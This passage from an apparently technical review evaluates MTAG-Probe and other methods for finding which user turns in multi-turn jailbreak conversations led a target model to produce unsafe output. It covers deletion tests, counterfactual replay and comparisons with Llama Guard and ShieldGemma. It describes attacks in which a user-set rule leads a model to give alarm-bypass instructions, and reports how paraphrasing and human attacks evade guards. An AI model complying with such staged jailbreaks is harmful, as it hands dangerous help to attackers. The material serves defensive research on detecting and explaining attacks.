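A simpler approach is to ask a language model which turns were responsible. Subramanian and colleagues tried this with the target model that had produced the unsafe reply and with the safety judge that had helped label the data. The table compares them on the 250 test conversations for which both answered in a usable format.

| Measure (%) | MTAG-Probe | Target model | Safety judge |
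|---|---|---|---|
| Turn precision | 56.2 | 25.8 | 30.8 |
| Turn recall | 73.3 | 57.1 | 55.2 |
| Turn F1 | 63.6 | 35.6 | 39.5 |
| Top-ranked turn is evidence | 85.0 | 59.0 | 83.0 |
| False attribution | 28.7 | 99.3 | 94.7 |

False attribution is the share of conversations without confirmed turn evidence in which the method still marked a turn. The target model and the judge both did this in nearly every such conversation. A model asked to find the evidence for an unsafe outcome may simply accept that the outcome was unsafe. Islam and Surdeanu tried to filter the same tendency out of their word labels.

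The judge can rank turns about as well as MTAG-Probe. Its average precision, which is high when evidence turns rank above the others, was 93.1, and MTAG-Probe's was 92.7. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the judge does worse because it marks too much. That explains most of the gap. If the judge kept its recall but made no false marks, its F1 would rise from 39.5 to 71. But it also missed 45% of the evidence turns, while MTAG-Probe missed 27%.

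In practice, a reviewer would probably ask for the responsible turns only after a guard had flagged the conversation. The judge would then not see many of the harmless conversations in which it marked turns, and the comparison would be closer. The judges were Mistral models with 7 and 24 billion parameters, and 27% of their answers were unusable. GPT-6 Astra helped write the conversations but did not judge them, so the results don't show how well a current frontier model would do.

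Language models can do much worse when they have to name one exact step. Shah cites an accuracy of about 14% for the best judges on a benchmark of failed AI agents. That task is not directly comparable to MTAG-Bench, where each conversation has about two evidence turns and choosing any of them first counts as correct.

Position could also make MTAG-Bench easier than it seems. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of benchmarks for failed agents in which always choosing the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time. The candidate turns in MTAG-Bench partly cluster around the first unsafe reply, so a rule that always marks the turn just before that reply might score well. Subramanian and colleagues report no turn F1 for this rule. A rule that chose the user's final message did badly in their deletion tests, but the first unsafe reply may come well before that message.

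### Gradients on the target model

Subramanian and colleagues also tested gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the target model. They used both methods to measure how much the user's earlier words contributed to the likelihood of the entire first unsafe reply. Measuring the entire reply avoids the problem of unsafe replies whose first token looks harmless.

| Method | Turn average precision | Top-ranked turn is evidence |
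|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| Gradient times input | 83.1% | 71.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 76.0% | 49.5% |

This test is fairer than the one in which LEG beat LIME and SHAP. LEG's word labels were generated by another model, whereas these labels come from changing the target's input and observing its behaviour, which an explanation of the target should predict. MTAG-Probe still had the advantage of training on hundreds of conversations labelled by the same procedure.

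The gradient methods also hold the target's earlier replies fixed, so unlike the replay labels, they miss any effect a user's message has by changing those replies.

The scores for passages within turns need more caution. MTAG-Probe reached a span F1 of 91.5, compared with 75.6 for the target model's own explanation and 71.5 for the judge. The researchers calculated F1 over characters, using only text with a usable label. In the conversations they used for the gradient comparison, 82.4% of the scored characters counted as evidence, so marking every character as evidence would give a precision of 82.4%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 90. If the share was similar in the main test, MTAG-Probe's span F1 is only slightly higher than marking every character would give.

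A measure that corrects for this is a better test. MTAG-Probe's scores ranked a randomly chosen evidence character above a randomly chosen other character 94.4% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Integrated Gradients, 51.7% for gradient times input, and 50% for chance. MTAG-Probe therefore distinguishes the labelled passages from the controls, which the span F1 alone could not have shown.

### Better detection, worse location

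The researchers trained four variants of MTAG-Probe, changing one part of the design in each. The flip rate in the next table is the share of unsafe test conversations for which a variant's own verdict changed to "safe" after the researchers deleted the 15% of user words it had scored highest.

| Variant | Detection average precision | Turn F1 | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 94.5 | 61.9 | 48.4% |
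| No comparison between turns | 97.5 | 50.6 | 17.0% |
| Encoder kept frozen | 96.1 | 59.7 | 45.1% |
| All tasks trained from the start | 95.0 | 55.8 | 31.3% |
| Trained for detection only | 96.3 | 6.8 | 4.9% |

The full model's turn F1 is slightly lower here than before because this test includes conversations that the language models could not answer properly.

Without the layers that compare turns, MTAG-Probe was better at detecting unsafe conversations but worse at locating the evidence. One plausible reason is that the input includes the unsafe reply, which a detector can recognise without looking at other turns. It has to connect several turns to find which earlier message led to that reply. A developer who chose between these two variants by detection accuracy would pick the one that locates evidence less well.

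The fall in the flip rate from 48.4% to 17.0% is harder to interpret than the fall in turn F1, because each variant's flip rate depends on its own verdict. The variant without the comparison may have chosen less important words, or it may rely on evidence in so many places that deleting 15% of the user's words doesn't change its verdict. For example, the unsafe reply stays in the conversation whichever user words are deleted.

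The variant in the last row had untrained turn and token heads, so their scores were essentially arbitrary. The row is therefore weak support for Subramanian and colleagues' conclusion that training for detection alone is not enough to locate evidence. The variant's hidden states might still contain the location of the evidence, as Fang and colleagues found for a guard trained only on whole-text labels. A better test would be to train new turn and token heads on the variant's frozen hidden states, or to remove one turn at a time and record the change in its verdict.

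Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences, such as 61.9 versus 59.7, may be chance. The results also depend on the choice of design. The researchers compared six designs on development data and chose one with an unusually high flip rate. A close alternative had better average precision for detection (97.5 versus 96.1) and for turns (94.6 versus 90.6), but its flip rate was only 9.9%, versus 41.2%. Which design is better at finding evidence therefore depends heavily on whether one trusts the replay labels or the deletion test.

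### Marks in harmless conversations

On the full test set, MTAG-Probe marked at least one turn in 26.6% of the 237 conversations without confirmed turn evidence. Some of those marks may be correct, because at least 55 of the 237 conversations are labeled unsafe even though no single replacement produced confirmed turn evidence. For example, if the user had repeated the rule, MTAG-Probe could mark a real cause and the test would count it as an error.

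The 587 difficult harmless conversations do not have this ambiguity. They contain safety-related language but no harmful aim, and the researchers kept only those in which the target's behaviour was clearly harmless.

| Method | Harmless conversations with a marked turn or word |
|---|---|
| SurfaceRisk word list | 37.1% |
| MTAG-Probe | 42.2% |
| Safety judge | 81.6% |
| Target model | 93.9% |

MTAG-Probe marked harmless conversations much less often than the language models did, but slightly more often than the word list. The list's lower rate doesn't show that it works well, since a list that matched nothing would never mark a harmless conversation. MTAG-Probe's rate is still too high for a reviewer to treat a mark as proof of an attack. It marked about three user turns in each of the 248 harmless conversations where it marked any, so a reviewer would often see what looked like a pattern.

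An operator could show the marks only when MTAG-Probe also classified the whole conversation as unsafe. It did so for 120 of the 587 conversations, so the share with visible marks would fall from 42.2% to at most 20.4%. Where marks were still visible, however, the highlighted turns would appear to support a false alarm.

### Reworded messages and human attackers

Paraphrasing the user's messages while leaving the replies unchanged lowered turn F1 from 61.9 to 46.9. Span F1 fell only from 91.4 to 88.0, but that measure is insensitive. MTAG-Probe's scores for the same turns before and after paraphrasing had a rank correlation of only 0.42, where 1 would mean the order had not changed.

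Some of this drop may come from incorrect labels. The test assumes that a paraphrased turn influences the target exactly as the original did, and nobody reran the replays to check. A jailbreak can depend on its wording, so a paraphrase might remove the effect that made the turn count as evidence. But a drop this large also suggests that MTAG-Probe relies partly on phrasing, which an attacker can vary freely.

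The data are mostly synthetic, and MTAG-Probe's detection rate varies by source. It caught 92.2% of the attacks that Qwen models wrote turn by turn, but only 68.6% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes MHJ as a set of 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. MTAG-Probe detected only 16.8% of these, compared with 35.2% for Llama Guard and 28.9% for ShieldGemma.

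The guards did not see the final reply in the MHJ test, which makes detection harder. The comparison also doesn't include false alarms. MHJ has no turn labels from replay, so the test measures only detection. MTAG-Probe might locate evidence in a conversation that it fails to flag, but the low detection rate is a reason to doubt that its turn scores would be accurate on human attacks.

### Causes in the assistant's own replies

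MTAG-Probe marks only user turns, so in the burglar conversation it can mark the rule but not the reply in which the target agrees to follow it. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction leaves out failures to which an earlier reply, a retrieved document or a tool's output contributed.

A model's earlier replies can strongly affect the final result, at least in ordinary tasks. Li, Li and colleagues studied 237 conversations in which a model did worse when it received a task in pieces than all at once. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies at a time with the word "Acknowledged". In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final result, and in two thirds of those, several did. The true share is probably lower, because they selected conversations with poor results and did not rerun them unchanged, and some might have improved on a second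 attempt anyway.

The same test would work on a jailbreak. A researcher could replace the target's agreement to the rule with "Acknowledged", keep all of the user's messages, and see whether the target still gave the alarm instructions. If it did, the rule would be enough to produce them without the agreement.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) takes another approach, which covers both speakers' turns. It averages the target's hidden states over each turn, breaks the average into features with a sparse autoencoder, and uses gradients to estimate how features in earlier turns affect those in later ones. The researchers applied this to a 14-turn conversation in which a model first refused, then complied, and finally produced degenerate text. Automatic pruning reduced the network of influences from 7,239 features and 10.4 million connections to about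 1,300 features and 110,000 connections, and the researchers then picked out a chain of influences by hand.

The method has not been scored on locating the causes of jailbreaks, and its signal was weak in a simpler test. The researchers wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs of instructions and asked eight questions, each meant to draw on one paragraph. The right paragraph's share of influence was always higher than it was for a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points.

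## How can we tell whether the highlighted text mattered?

The usual way to check highlighted text is to delete it, run the model again and see whether the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two measures. Let m(x) be the probability of "unsafe" that a guard gives to a conversation x, and let r be the highlighted text. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

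sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score means the guard's verdict depended on the highlighted text. Lower scores are better for sufficiency, where a score near zero means the highlighted text is enough by itself to produce the verdict.

Suppose the user in the burglar conversation threatens the nightwatchman twice, and a guard that reacts to threats gives the whole conversation a probability of 0.90. The table uses invented numbers to compare three possible highlights.

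| Highlighted text | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both threats | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| The first threat | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| The word "kill" in both threats | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Highlighting both threats scores well on both measures. The first threat is nearly enough to produce the verdict on its own, but removing it doesn't change the verdict because the second threat remains. Removing the word "kill" does change the verdict, although the word isn't enough to produce it on its own. Comprehensiveness therefore ranks "kill" above the first threat, and sufficiency ranks them the other way round.

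Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity measures how well the scores predict the size of the change when the input is altered. They argue that people have to justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is for. For example, a developer who wants to remove everything that triggers a guard needs high comprehensiveness, while an auditor checking whether one passage was enough to cause a block needs good sufficiency.

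The result also depends on how much text the test removes. DeYoung and colleagues therefore averaged over deletions of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and repeated the test with randomly ordered tokens. On film reviews, the average comprehensiveness was 0.187 for tokens chosen by LIME and 0.058 for randomly ordered tokens. The random score provides a baseline, since deleting any words can lower a model's confidence.

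### Why deletion can mislead

A score can also fall because the shortened text is unlike anything the model saw in training. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far this can distort the results. They built a wrapper around an ordinary classifier, using a second model to detect whether a text is complete, contains only the highlighted words, or has those words missing. The wrapper passes complete texts to the original classifier, so the predictions and highlights normally stay the same. When it detects that the highlighted words are missing, it sets the probability of the original label to 0.

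In one example, a classifier is 70% confident that a short film review is positive, and 40% confident after the highlighted words are deleted. This drop in confidence, called comprehensiveness, is 0.3. A wrapper around the classifier lowers the second figure to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7 even though the highlighted words are the same.

On real film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights from 0.18 to 0.89, and that of randomly chosen highlights from 0.01 to 0.65. Without the wrapper, the best method, LIME, scored 0.38. The classifier's F1 on complete reviews stayed at 92.4.

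There is no sign that any guard developer has done this on purpose. But the experiment shows that a deletion score can depend almost entirely on texts the guard would never receive in use, and a guard could behave oddly on such texts by accident. Some researchers retrain the model on shortened texts to avoid the problem, but as Hsia and colleagues point out, the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining.

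Another response is to use "soft" tests, which delete less abruptly by keeping or removing each word at random, with a probability that depends on its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* points out that a method can do better on these tests just because more of the prompt survives. If one method gives the words of a 20-word prompt an average score of 0.6 and another gives them 0.3, a test that keeps high-scoring words will keep about 12 words for the first method and 6 for the second. The paper fixes this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words.

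Several newer critiques come from work on images, so they apply less directly to guards. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) warns that a test's result can depend considerably on what replaces the removed content. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that one deletion-based check could not distinguish real explanations from random ones. In *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026), one method of revealing an image piece by piece raised a classifier's total response by roughly 80%, but most of the increase came from contradiction and fragility rather than evidence for the label. A large change in output after deleting the highlighted text is therefore weak evidence that the text mattered, unless deleting other text in the same way produces a much smaller change.

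### Deleting words from MTAG-Probe's input

Subramanian and colleagues ran several tests of this kind on MTAG-Probe, the model they trained to predict which user turns led a target model to comply. In the simplest, they deleted the user words that MTAG-Probe had scored highest, kept every assistant reply, and ran MTAG-Probe again. Each alternative method deleted the same number of words, which avoids the problem with soft tests. The table shows the share of the 182 unsafe test conversations in which the verdict changed from "unsafe" to "safe".

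| Words deleted | 5% of user words | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe's highest-scoring words | 26.9% | 40.1% | 48.4% | 49.5% |
| Random passages in the turns MTAG-Probe chose | 23.1% | 35.8% | 44.0% | 49.2% |
| Words chosen by leave-one-turn-out | 15.4% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 38.5% |
| Random words | 3.6% | 8.4% | 11.2% | 15.5% |
| Words from the user's last message | 1.1% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
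| Words chosen by the SurfaceRisk list | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

These rates understate the effect on the conversations that MTAG-Probe flagged, because they also count the 39 of 182 that it had missed, which were already labeled "safe". At the 15% budget, about 88 of the 143 flagged conversations (62%) changed to "safe".

Most of the effect comes from choosing the right turns. For the second row, the researchers deleted the same number of words from each turn as in the first row, in passages of the same length, but chose the passages at random. At 15%, random deletion changed only about eight fewer verdicts than deleting the words MTAG-Probe had picked, and at 20% there was almost no difference.

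The word scores may still be useful. The conversations average nearly nine user turns, so 15% of the user's words is more than an average turn. If the words MTAG-Probe selects are mostly in one or two turns, the test deletes most of the words in those turns, and random passages of the same total length will include many of the same words. The 5% budget is a better test of word choice, but the gap there is only 3.8 points.

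Leave-one-turn-out has lower rates, even though it directly measures what changes MTAG-Probe's verdict. One likely reason is that it gives low scores to turns that repeat the same evidence.

When the researchers kept the user's final request and deleted only earlier words, 35.7% of verdicts still changed, compared with 11.0% for random words, so MTAG-Probe's verdict depends on earlier context as well as the last request. Deleting random passages from the chosen turns also changed 35.7% of verdicts, so the choice of words within those turns made no difference to the rate. When the researchers deleted only words outside the SurfaceRisk list of risky vocabulary, 46.2% of verdicts changed, so the effect does not depend mainly on openly alarming words.

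The researchers also replaced the letters of each chosen word with spaces instead of deleting the word, and 50.0% of the verdicts changed. This is a weak check on whether the choice of replacement matters, because spaces remove the word just as deletion does. Replacing the chosen words with neutral words of about the same length would have tested whether the gaps themselves affected the verdict.

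SurfaceRisk's result, 1.1% at every budget, is weaker evidence than it seems that alarming words play no part, because many conversations contain few or no words from the list. The method then fills its quota with other words, in order of their position in the conversation, so it partly tests the effect of deleting text from one place. A fairer test of vocabulary would include only conversations with enough risky words.

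Even with good controls, a detector can be wrong to change its verdict to "safe". The assistant's replies stay in the transcript, so the burglar conversation would still contain working alarm instructions after the user's rule was removed, and a good detector should still classify it as unsafe. If MTAG-Probe changes its verdict, this shows that its marks are faithful to its own decision, but also that it relied too much on the user's messages.

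### Replaying the conversation without the marked words

To test whether the marked words influenced the target model, Subramanian and colleagues used counterfactual replay, deleting 15% of the user's words and leaving the rest unchanged. They restarted every version of a conversation from the same turn with the same three random seeds, which control the randomness in the target's wording.

Many failures did not recur even when nothing was deleted. The judge models that had helped build the dataset found unsafe final replies in only 99 of the 182 conversations. Gemma-4-31B, a newer judge that had played no part in creating or labelling the data, found unsafe final replies in only 51. The next table covers these two sets separately.

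| Words deleted | Final reply became safe, original judges | Final reply became safe, Gemma | All later replies became safe, original judges | All later replies became safe, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe's choice | 84.3% | 84.3% | 55.8% | 70.4% |
| Random words | 49.5% | 43.1% | 27.4% | 27.6% |
| SurfaceRisk's choice | 33.5% | 39.9% | 28.8% | 40.3% |

The two figures of 84.3% are weaker confirmation than they seem, because the judges disagreed widely about which replies were unsafe in the first place. The comparison with random deletion is more informative. MTAG-Probe's choice did better than random deletion by 34.8 percentage points with the original judges and by 41.2 with Gemma. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (24.2 to 45.5 and 23.5 to 56.9), but both exclude zero. This is good evidence that the marked words, taken together, mattered more to the target than an equal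 number of other words.

We can't conclude that the marked words caused 84.3% of the failures, because deleting arbitrary words ended nearly half of them. Any deletion can make a request unclear, or change an early reply and so alter the rest of the conversation. Chance may also play a part, because even with the same seed, a slightly different input can lead the target to choose different words. As in Canale and Soulis's placebo runs for AI agents, the researchers could rerun each unaltered conversation with new seeds to see how often an unsafe final reply becomes safe without any deletion.

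The target may also reply safely just because the deletion removed the harmful request, such as the question about the alarm. The researchers kept the final request in place when they tested MTAG-Probe's own verdicts, but they report no replay that did the same. Such a replay would show more clearly whether the marks also identify earlier turns, such as the rule about the burglar, that made the target comply.

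Checking only the final reply can also miss harm earlier in the conversation. With the original judges, MTAG-Probe's deletions made the final reply safe in 84.3% of conversations, but made every later reply safe in only 55.8%. In the other 44.2%, an operator who deleted the marked words and continued from there would still get at least one unsafe reply.

### Comparing the marks with people's judgement

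Subramanian and colleagues also asked two people to read all 182 conversations. Each marked the user turns they considered essential to the unsafe outcome, before seeing MTAG-Probe's marks and without knowing how the dataset had labelled the conversations.

Both annotators judged the outcome unsafe or partly unsafe in 117 of the 182 supposedly unsafe test conversations, and only one did in another 17. The remaining 48, more than a quarter of the total, looked harmless or unclear to both. The researchers used only the 117 agreed cases for the main comparison.

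MTAG-Probe had a "hit" in 116 of the 117 conversations, or 99.1%. A hit means that it highlighted words in at least one turn that the first annotator called essential and at least one that the second called essential. These can be different turns, so if one annotator chose the rule about the burglar and the other chose the question about the alarm, highlighting words in both would count as a hit even though the annotators disagreed.

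The hit rate also doesn't measure false marks, since MTAG-Probe could highlight several irrelevant turns and still score a hit. Precision is more useful for this, and on average 76.2% of the turns with highlighted words were ones that at least one annotator had called essential. Neither annotator had chosen the remaining quarter or so. Recall was 79.4% against all the turns that either annotator chose.

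In each conversation, the other methods selected the same number of turns as MTAG-Probe had touched. The hit rate was 70.9% for leave-one-turn-out, 34.8% for random turns and 18.8% for SurfaceRisk. In all 33 conversations where MTAG-Probe and leave-one-turn-out had different results, MTAG-Probe had the hit.

The two annotators agreed on 126 essential turns across 108 conversations, and MTAG-Probe found 121 of them. This is a stronger result than the hit rate because it counts only the specific turns that both annotators chose. But it provides no evidence that MTAG-Probe highlights the right words within those turns.

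Agreement with people also shows only that the marks are plausible, not faithful. In the film reviews that DeYoung and colleagues tested, attention matched people's markings better than LIME did (0.417 versus 0.280 on a ranking measure), but LIME's choices had higher comprehensiveness. The annotators in the MTAG-Probe study marked what they thought had led to an unsafe reply, without rerunning the target. Leave-one-turn-out measures what affects MTAG-Probe's verdict, so it could be faithful to that verdict and still disagree with the annotators.

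### Do the marks work on Llama Guard and ShieldGemma?

None of these tests involves an existing guard, so Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted text affects the verdicts of two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. They used the conversations from *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, which they had not used before and which were not in MTAG-Probe's training data. MTAG-Probe selected the words to delete, and both guards judged each conversation before and after the deletion. The table gives the share of each guard's unsafe verdicts that became safe, rounded to the nearest percent.

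| Guard and share of user words deleted | MTAG-Probe's choice | Random words | SurfaceRisk's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, 15% | 51% | 18% | 7% |
| Llama Guard, 20% | 61% | 23% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma, 15% | 29% | 15% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma, 20% | 35% | 17% | 9% |

At the 15% budget, deleting the text MTAG-Probe selected changed Llama Guard's verdict 50.6% of the time and ShieldGemma's 28.7% of the time, compared with 17.7% and 15.2% for random words. When a verdict changes, it depended on something in the deleted text. MTAG-Probe had no access to the guards, so the result also suggests that what led a target model to comply often overlaps with what leads a guard to flag the conversation.

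The evidence about either guard is still indirect, because MTAG-Probe would mark the same words whichever guard made the decision. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that a test of faithfulness must measure the quantity the explanation claims to explain. By that standard, the replay is the proper test of MTAG-Probe's marks. To explain Llama Guard, a researcher would score turns or words by their effect on Llama Guard itself. The comparison includes no such method, so it cannot show whether MTAG-Probe's choices are close to the best available.

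Half of Llama Guard's verdicts and more than two thirds of ShieldGemma's also stayed the same after the 15% deletion. Those guards may have relied on other words, the assistant's replies, or evidence that appeared in several places.

The gap between 50.6% and 28.7% also doesn't show that MTAG-Probe explains Llama Guard better than it explains ShieldGemma. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the highest and lowest possible scores on a deletion test depend on the model, so comparing raw scores across models can mislead. The two guards also flagged mostly different conversations. Of the 926 conversations that Llama Guard flagged, 871 had at least six user turns, compared with 594 of the 1,029 that ShieldGemma flagged.

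The confidence interval for Llama Guard's rate is 44.4% to 57.8%, which is wide for 926 conversations. Many of the conversations share a goal, because an AI attacker tried each goal 20 times with each of three attack methods. The full collection uses only 150 harmful goals. The researchers accounted for the repeated goals when they calculated the interval, but the result still rests on a narrower range of requests than a reader might expect from 926 conversations.

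### The attacks that neither guard flagged

Neither guard flagged 6,357 (79%) of the 8,057 conversations with a harmful goal, so these results cover only a small part of the collection. Both guards flagged 255 of the same conversations, compared with about 118 expected if they had made their choices independently. They therefore agreed somewhat, but not much.

Some of those 6,357 may not be real misses. The guards' input ended at the user's last message, so it left out the final reply, where an attack often succeeds. Husieva and Alvarez labelled the success of each attack separately from its goal, and Subramanian and colleagues do not say whether they kept only the successful ones. A few of the goals are also debatable, such as getting a graphic description of a soldier's combat wounds, which a guard could reasonably allow.

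MTAG-Probe flagged 45.2% of the same conversations, about four times as many as either guard. The guards may have missed many attacks that MTAG-Probe detected, but the comparison does not measure false alarms, so MTAG-Probe may flag more conversations of every kind.

The deletion test counts only changes from "unsafe" to "safe", so it cannot explain why a guard missed a harmful conversation. Deleting text that may have kept the guard's score low could help explain a miss. Djema and colleagues did this with single prompts, but Subramanian and colleagues did not try it on these conversations.
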